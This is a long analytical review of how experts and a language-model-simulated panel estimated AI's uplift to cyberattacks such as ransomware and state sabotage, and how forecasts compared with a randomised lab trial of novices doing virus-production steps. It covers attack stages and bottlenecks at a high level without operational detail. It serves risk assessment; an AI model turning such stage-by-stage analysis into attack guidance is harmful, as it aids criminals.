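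SaferAI asked 43 specialists to estimate AI's effect, and nine agreed. They followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the online discussion. As in the March 2025 pilot, each question described the hardest exercise an AI model could solve. Some exercises came from Cybench and others from BountyBench, which tests whether AI can find, exploit or fix real software flaws.

### What the nine experts disagreed about

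The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the exercises got harder. Probabilities may have varied less partly because they can't exceed 100%. If a step already works 80% of the time, two experts who both expect AI to help can differ by at most 20 percentage points. But one might expect twice as many attackers and the other ten times as many. The closer agreement on probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the experts understood the steps better.

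Their reasons are more informative than the spread.

| Part of the attack | Why AI might help a lot | Why it might help little |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Newcomers could operate without a larger gang | Gangs want deposits, and victims take known names more seriously |
| Attempts per group | AI speeds up slow technical work | More attacks attract more attention |
| Initial access | AI that can exploit real flaws might nearly always get in | Solving only the easier exercises adds almost nothing |
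| Execution (running malicious code) | Weaker groups could catch up | Established groups already have the skill |
| Privilege escalation | Many small firms configure their defences badly | Success depends mainly on the victim's set-up |
| Lateral movement | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | An AI that got this far would know the network well | Good backups or strong detection can still defeat the attack |
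| Getting paid | AI could write more persuasively and find more damaging data | Company policy and professional negotiators often decide |

For initial access, the panel expected little gain from AI that could solve only the easier exercises, a jump once it could solve harder ones, and little further gain after that. For impact, it expected almost no gain until AI could solve harder exercises, then a steep rise. A developer who tested a model just below one of these jumps could find it harmless and badly underestimate the risk from its successor.

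The discussion of execution also showed that the question was ambiguous, because "average" could mean the average across groups or across attacks. One argument was that a few strong groups probably carry out most attacks, so helping weak groups would change the average group more than the average attack. Suppose that 20% of groups are strong, make 80% of the attacks and pass a step 70% of the time, while weak groups pass it 30% of the time. If AI raises the weak groups' rate to 60%, the average across groups rises from 38% to 62%, but the average across attacks rises only from 62% to 68%. Experts should estimate the average across attacks because expected damage depends on it.

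SaferAI also tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The nine correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. An expert with a low correlation may be overconfident, or may know something that the others don't. Seed questions could help distinguish these cases, but SaferAI gave all nine experts equal weight.

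The team disclosed two odd answers. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, which implies that AI would make attackers less effective. SaferAI suspected that the expert had ignored the baseline, but the expert may have rejected it and estimated from scratch. Another expert gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels of AI ability. This would be sensible if the expert thought the exercises had no bearing on that factor, as might be the case for a victim's willingness to pay.

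### Experts simulated by a language model

For the simulated panel, SaferAI had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five characters, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a specialist in the behaviour of criminal groups. The team used a single round because feedback between the characters made no significant difference to the quality of the estimates. One human expert then checked the results for implausible figures.

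SaferAI compared the two panels on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. However, a small error in a probability can be a large error in uplift. For example, if a step has a baseline probability of 60% and the human panel puts it at 70% with AI, a simulated estimate of 66% is only about 6% lower but implies an uplift of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

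The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human panel's. The model compounds these differences by multiplying the number of groups, their attempts and the damage. If the simulated estimates of all three were half the human ones, the simulated total would be one eighth of the human total. In the full calculation, the human panel expected a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

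The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. All five characters ran on the same language model, so they may share its mistakes. The human panel's uncertainty about the total grew as AI became more capable, which is reasonable for abilities nobody has seen yet. The simulated panel's uncertainty did not follow this pattern and was lowest for the AI of the time.

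The simulated experts sometimes expected less uplift from AI that could solve a harder exercise, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. The human panel's total rose steadily as the exercises got harder, but these experts saw all the exercises at once, which may have encouraged them to give rising answers.

The comparison doesn't show which panel was closer to the truth. The human experts may have overestimated AI's effect on the number of attackers, or the simulated experts may have underestimated it. The comparison also covers only one type of crime, so it gives little reason to trust the simulated experts on sabotage or espionage by states, for which there was no human panel to compare them with.

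### Results across the nine scenarios

SaferAI calculated expected yearly damage for the best AI of October 2025 and for an imaginary AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks.

| Attack | Attacker | Modelled effect of AI available in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | One amateur | Largest rise in damage |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Damage rises through more attacks, not a better success rate |
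| Stealing login details to sell | One to three people | Damage rises, although some factors fall |
| Overloading a company's online services | About ten professionals | Damage rises, although some factors fall |
| Ransomware against a small firm | About ten professionals | Damage rises |
| Ransomware against a large firm | About ten professionals | Damage falls, although the success rate rises |
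| Sabotage of a smaller power company | Leading state agency | Damage rises |
| Sabotage of a larger power company | Leading state agency | Damage rises |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top state unit | Damage falls, as does every main factor |

Greater AI ability increased the modelled damage, but more skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of a change. The simulated experts expected fear of the police and lack of infrastructure to hold attackers back.

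The paired scenarios gave no clear sign that AI lets attackers move up to larger victims. Ransomware groups attacking small firms became more numerous and successful, while those attacking large firms changed little. More attackers went after large power companies as AI improved, but successful attacks on them rose less than those on small power companies.

The two falls in damage have two explanations. The simulated experts argued in their written reasons that the AI of the time could mislead attackers or slow them down, and small reductions in several factors multiply into a large one. AI could plausibly hinder attackers for a short time, but skilled attackers could stop using it. The simulated experts acknowledged that a top state unit could limit the problem.

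The other explanation is a quirk of the simulated answers. Some baseline estimates had wide, lopsided ranges, and the language model often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones. Suppose the baseline number of groups has a triangular distribution from 1 to 40 with its peak at 10, so the average is 17. A simulated expert raises the most likely number to 11 but gives a range of 8 to 14, so the average is 11. The expert has predicted slightly more attackers, but the average has fallen by 35%. This quirk may also have made some of the rises in other scenarios too small.

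### Steps that gain most and steps that limit most

The summary of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists execution, impact and initial access as the tactics that gain most from AI. The results section adds lateral movement and privilege escalation. Neither list applies to every scenario. With the AI of October 2025, initial access was among the largest contributors in many scenarios, but its chance of success fell in others.

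The choice of questions also shaped the list. In the small-firm ransomware model, SaferAI left out three of the 14 tactics, set two at 100%, and skipped four more under its 85% rule. The remaining five are the ones in the results section. No other tactic could have shown a gain in that scenario, because nobody estimated AI's effect on it.

For the same scenario, the table compares SaferAI's baseline with the simulated experts' most likely values.

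| Step | Baseline | With AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks | Gain from that AI | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% | 1.2 | 2 |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Four skipped steps together | 59% | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated | 1.7 |
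| Getting paid | 30% | 34% | 30% | 1 | 3.3 |

Execution is the hardest technical step, but initial access gains the most from the stronger AI. The order of these two steps is uncertain because SaferAI's plausible ranges overlap almost completely, at 20% to 90% for execution and 25% to 90% for initial access. The four skipped steps together have about as much room for improvement as initial access.

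Attackers are less likely to get paid than to succeed at any technical step, and the stronger AI barely changes their chance of payment. Payment is therefore the main bottleneck for the criminals. The low chance of payment protects victims much less, because recovery accounts for about $650,000 of the $815,000 in damage. A government that wants to make ransomware unprofitable might concentrate on payments, but a company that wants to keep operating would do better to stop the attack earlier.

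### What the figures can support

SaferAI warned about the exact numbers but thought the results could help set priorities. The ranking of tactics is less reliable for this than SaferAI suggested, because it depends on simulated experts in at least eight scenarios. Simulated experts tend to narrow the ranges, which can change a step's average even when its most likely value stays the same.

The totals are extremely uncertain. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated panel's 90% range for yearly damage ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion with the AI of October 2025, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion with the stronger AI. The first range spans a factor of nearly 200, which removes most of the advantage that Murray and colleagues claim for numerical predictions. They argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words like "significantly", since anyone can compare a predicted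 tenfold rise with recorded losses.

Translating test scores into "the AI of October 2025" added another error. On BountyBench, the best system that SaferAI knew of found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many ranks it could add up, starting from 1, without exceeding that total. The first 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI modelled the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the harder ones. In reality, the system had found only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones.

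The models also leave out improvements in defences, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools sooner than defenders. That may be true at first, but the omission makes the estimates for future AI less reliable, because defenders would have had more time to respond.

The human experts' reasons are the most useful result. The experts disagreed widely about lateral movement, and SaferAI concedes that neither benchmark suits that step. A realistic test of moving through a defended network could therefore reduce the disagreement more than another set of coding exercises would. Ransom negotiation also lacked a suitable benchmark, so the panel had to judge AI's bargaining ability from hacking exercises.

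### Other cyber panels

The closest comparison is with Rodriguez and colleagues' Google specialists, whose estimates attribute 36% of an average attack's cost to preparing malicious software and 19% to reconnaissance. SaferAI's small-firm ransomware model gives both steps a 100% chance of success, so neither can be a bottleneck in that model. The results are compatible, because attackers may nearly always complete these steps and still spend most of their money on them. If AI halved the cost of both, an average attack would cost about 28% less, and the same budget would pay for nearly 1.4 times as many attacks. In SaferAI's model, this would appear mainly as more attempts.

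SaferAI's March 2025 pilot asked about developing and deploying malware, which most closely matches execution in the later study. For the AI of the time, the human experts' estimates in the pilot implied a gain of 1.2 to 1.4, and the simulated experts' estimates also implied about 1.2. For AI that solved nearly all the exercises, the human range rose to 1.6 to 2.6, while the simulated figure stayed at 1.2. This fits the pattern of simulated experts being more cautious than human ones. But the pilot's attackers faced a large company and started from a 25% chance of success, which left more room to improve.

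Other cyber panels asked different questions. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends Campbell's three-round Delphi as a model. In that study, 20 security practitioners agreed on three priority problems and a set of defences against attacks that trick employees. According to the review, a Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". Experts can agree on the best defence without agreeing on how often attackers fail, so such results can't supply failure rates for the steps of an attack.

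The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated cyberattacks and weapons as a single category, but AI's hacking ability also fell under a second category, "dangerous capabilities". They gave the second category a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued. Losses above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, but Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs about five times that much each year. The answers therefore depend on how much of that damage each expert attributed to AI, and they don't show which step of an attack the experts expected AI to make easier.

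## How the judgments compare with later trials and benchmarks

Researchers can use benchmarks to check a panel's forecasts of AI capability, such as the year in which AI will match specialists on a set of written questions. They can use randomised trials to check forecasts of uplift, but only for the people, tasks and AI models in the trial. Neither method can check an estimate for a whole attack. An expert could predict every test result correctly and still be badly wrong about the risk, because nobody in a benchmark or trial decides to hurt people, buys materials under suspicion or hides from the police.

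### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most informative check so far is the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

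The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to work out how to do each task and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used low-risk materials and represented stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

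Four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without them completed all three core tasks. This table's single-task success rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and its ratios come from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Gain from models (ratio) | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
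| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish whether models changed the success rate at any task. For the core tasks, the results are compatible with anything from models cutting novices' chances to a quarter to multiplying them by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect a rise in the success rate from about 19% to 40%. But so few novices succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

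The team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The estimated gain on a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability that AI models helped at all was 85.5%. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the team hadn't planned it in advance.

Some weaker evidence also suggests that the models helped a little. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team recorded. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of people with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of people without. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but the team made several such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so one could easily look significant by chance.

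The results also show that a risk model can understate novices' chances if it multiplies the average success rates for each step. Multiplying the internet-only rates for the three core tasks (55% × 18% × 12%) gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of that group completed all three, more than five times as many. One reason is that participants could attempt virus production only after growing cells successfully, so the product counts failures at cell culture twice. Another is that people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others. Of the nine who produced the virus using only the internet, five (56%) also completed the cloning, compared with 18% of the whole group.

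### The planners' own expectations

Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to decide how many people to recruit. The simulations gave an expected success rate for each core task, and these rates are among the few step-by-step predictions that anyone has been able to check.

| Task | Expected without models | Expected with models | Actual without | Actual with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
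| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners expected models to help least with cell culture and to add 27 percentage points to the success rate for cloning. In the trial, cell culture had the largest gain in percentage points and cloning had none. The planners also expected cloning to be the easiest of the three tasks for people without models, but it was much harder than cell culture.

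Cell culture bears on the dispute over tacit knowledge because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Hong and colleagues call this rate much higher than anticipated, although it is close to their own planning figure. An expert who assumed that novices could not learn such skills without a teacher would have been wrong about cell culture.

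### Forecasts of the trial

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median forecast for the core tasks was 12% without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters gave the lowest median forecasts and virologists the highest.

Luck may explain part of the error, since each group in the trial had fewer than 80 people. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals for the underlying success rates of about 3% to 14% without models and 2% to 13% with them. The median forecast of 12% for novices without models is inside their interval, so it may have been a reasonable estimate. For novices with models, the forecast of 27% is far above the interval and the superforecasters' 16% is also above it, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how well this group would do.

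It's less clear which group best predicted the effect of AI. The virologists' medians were the furthest from the actual rates, but they imply that AI multiplies the rate by only 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole panel. Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimates this factor at 1.32 for the three core tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists may therefore have predicted the factor most accurately, though the interval includes all three groups' figures.

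The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups didn't differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got 0.065 for the forecasts with models and 0.18 for those without. For superforecasters compared with the two groups of experts, the values were 0.24 and 0.73. When the team repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the medians kept the same order more than 75% of the time, so the order may have changed in up to a quarter of the samples.

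The team also scored everyone on twelve questions about the trial, using a rule that rewards ranges for being both narrow and correct. The top 15 scorers were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None of the 17 virologists made the top 15, which would have only about a 1.5% chance of happening if virologists were as good at this as everyone else. This is stronger evidence than the p-values, but the team chose the cut-off of 15 after trying others. The twelve questions come from a single trial, so they are a weak basis for performance weights.

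### How the results changed estimates of risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 best scorers, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A modest change makes sense. The question covered accidental releases as well as attacks, and a chatbot's help to novices has little to do with leaks from professional laboratories. Even for attacks, forecasters who thought most of the danger came from trained biologists had little reason to revise their estimates after a trial with undergraduates.

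The forecasters' answers also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the trial results, so some of the agreement could be false consensus. A comparison group that saw only the results would have helped to show how much of the agreement came from seeing other forecasters' estimates.

In the second survey, the median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it repeated it in 2030. These forecasts imply that five years of AI progress would add about six percentage points to the 2025 result.

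### A test result at least five years early

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about written tests. In its earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, which created the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats by then, another capability on the institute's list.

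The comparison is fair because the forecast and the result concern the same test and standard. The forecast's error was large. Someone who planned safeguards around the median forecast would have expected at least five more years.

Active Site gave the novices in its trial o3, which had matched the top team of virologists on the test a few months earlier. The model did not give them a measurable advantage on the core tasks. The experts underestimated the test score and overestimated the practical help, but the two surveys used different panels, so we can't conclude that the same people made both mistakes. The second panel answered after o3's test result was public, and some of its members may have expected a large gain in the laboratory because the model had done so well on the test.

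The timing also allows a rough check on a conditional forecast. The experts in the first survey gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the 2028 epidemic risk, which they raised to 1.5% on the assumption that AI would match the virologists by early 2026. That condition came true, but the second panel, answering afterwards, still put the risk of a similar event at 0.3%. Perhaps the second panel contained less worried people, or experts may change their minds less when something happens than they say they will when asked to imagine it.

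### What lies between a test score and a finished task

A model taking a test receives a complete question written by an expert, whereas a novice using a model has to notice the problem, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives virology test scores that show the effect of this difference. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices using models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% without a human. Novices using models thus scored about half as high as the models did alone, even though the test didn't require anyone to handle equipment.

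The novices' figure comes from research at Scale AI, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Novices with models did better on written biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and in some cases better than experts. Models therefore help novices with written tasks, but less than one would expect from the models' own scores.

There is a parallel in medicine, in a task that involves no manual work. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read about a patient's symptoms and decided what was wrong and what to do. Participants who used AI models decided no better than those who relied on web searches or their own judgment, even though the models excel at standard medical tests. The people using the models often didn't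 know what information the model needed, and many of its replies mixed good and bad advice.

Bad advice seems to have mattered in the laboratory too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the cloning task. (This is a different Rodriguez from the first author of Google DeepMind's cyber study.) Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before doing anything by hand, and a model could in principle make all of those choices.

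Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 were using the wrong pieces and another four had the wrong method, so laboratory work explains fewer of the failures than the original counts suggested.

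| Where the 60 people ended up | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | 4 | 31 |
| Right plan, but the work failed | 44 | 17 |
| Success | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with the right plan | 21% | 41% |

In the reanalysis, the main bottleneck is planning rather than manual skill. If the 31 people who didn't find the right plan had been as able as those who did, giving everyone a correct plan would have produced about 25 successes instead of 12. But the people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that better advice would have doubled the number of successes. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial could show a larger gain.

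Much of the low success rate at cloning now appears to reflect planning errors, which weakens the trial's apparent support for the view that tacit, hands-on skill is the main barrier for novices. AI developers can correct planning errors far more easily than they can give novices manual skill. However, 17 people with a workable plan still failed, and the reanalysis of cloning can't explain why so few people produced the virus.

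How people used the models is a less convincing explanation. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help when an experiment goes wrong. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a task conveys things that a written answer can't.

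Newer benchmarks are designed to measure the parts of laboratory work that older ones left out. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. They were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The scores are imprecise because there were only 20 tasks, each run once. The criteria are also based on one laboratory's decisions, and a different decision might sometimes have been just as sensible.

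OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks because questions built from the tidy images in scientific papers may not show how well a model handles failed experiments and conflicting results. An expert who sees a high score on an older test should therefore ask whether its questions left out the confusing parts of the work.

### What the trial can be compared with

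The trial is a fair test of forecasts about its own results. Comparing it with other estimates requires more care, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately without combining them into a complete project.

The closest comparison is with the test of laboratory skill in Righetti's risk model, which requires a trial to show that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to complete the work within three months. In Active Site's trial, the difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9, so an increase of 10 points looks unlikely for mid-2025 models. But the participants were mostly undergraduates, they had eight weeks instead of three months, and the tasks were easier than those an attacker would face. Righetti was also a senior author of the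 trial, so his view of what matters shaped both the model and the evidence.

The internet-only result of 6.6% can help check baseline estimates, but only as a rough upper limit on how often similar novices would succeed at harder work in eight weeks. It is consistent with Righetti's estimate that 1% of science graduates would succeed at the laboratory stage of an attack. An expert who had estimated 30% would have more reason to reconsider.

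The trial provides even less evidence about skilled attackers. A member of the trial team stresses in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the trial directly addressed only whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Studying whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much more difficult, because experts are hard to recruit and there is no established procedure to judge their success against.

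The same post warns that the trial could understate what AI offers in practice, because people may need months to learn to use a model well and other companies may build tools that make models easier to use. Hong and colleagues likewise caution against treating their result as a worst case. Four new leading models appeared during the trial, so the models it tested were soon out of date. The post proposes repeating such trials about twice a year, and puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, comparable to leading biology benchmarks. On that evidence, the shortage of people who can run a trial is a bigger obstacle than the money.

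### What would settle the disagreement in cyber

The cyber estimates are harder to check. SaferAI's panels estimated an attacker's chance of success assuming that an AI model could solve a given exercise. They didn't forecast when AI would solve it or how people would perform in a trial. In the March 2025 pilot, the two groups disagreed about the hardest exercise partly because one group doubted that isolated contest puzzles resemble real malware work.

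Later scores on Cybench can't show which group was right. If a new model solves harder exercises, an assessor should use the panel's estimates for those exercises, but still has to choose between the two groups' figures. That choice would matter more if a model solved every exercise, because the groups disagreed most about the hardest one.

A score also may not show which exercises a model solved. The BountyBench results showed that a model can solve some hard exercises and fail most of the easy ones. If AI and people find different things difficult, the hardest exercise a model can solve is a poor description of its abilities, and experts should see the full list of its successes and failures.

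A cyber range is a better test of the doubts about scores on isolated puzzles. It is a simulated network in which a model has to link many steps into one intrusion and decide for itself what to try next. If models with similar contest scores differed widely in their progress through a range, the doubters would have good reason to discount those scores. If contest scores and range progress rose together, that would support the more worried group's interpretation. The range also needs active defenders, because noisy trial and error may work in an undefended network but fail against an alert security team.

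The less worried group also thought that few criminals know how to use a language model well. A range in which the model works alone can't test that. The laboratory trial lends the argument some support, since novices got much less from the models than one would expect from test scores. But a chatbot can't handle laboratory equipment, so a person has to carry out its advice. In an intrusion, a model with suitable tools can carry out many steps itself, so the user's skill may matter less. To measure how much it matters, researchers could randomly assign people with modest hacking skills to work with or without AI, and have both groups attack the same defended range.

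A real intrusion carried out mostly by AI would show that contest skills can carry over to real networks, but nobody in the pilot denied this. Even the less worried group raised the attacker's chance from 25% to 38% for the hardest exercise, while the other group raised it to 72%. To choose between those figures, an assessor needs to know how many attempts failed. Forty known intrusions would be a 67% success rate if attackers had made 60 attempts, and 10% if they had made 400. AI developers are in the best position to estimate the number of attempts, because their logs also include attackers who asked for help and failed. Developers would still have to find out what happened after each conversation ended, and their logs would not include attackers who run a model on their own computers.
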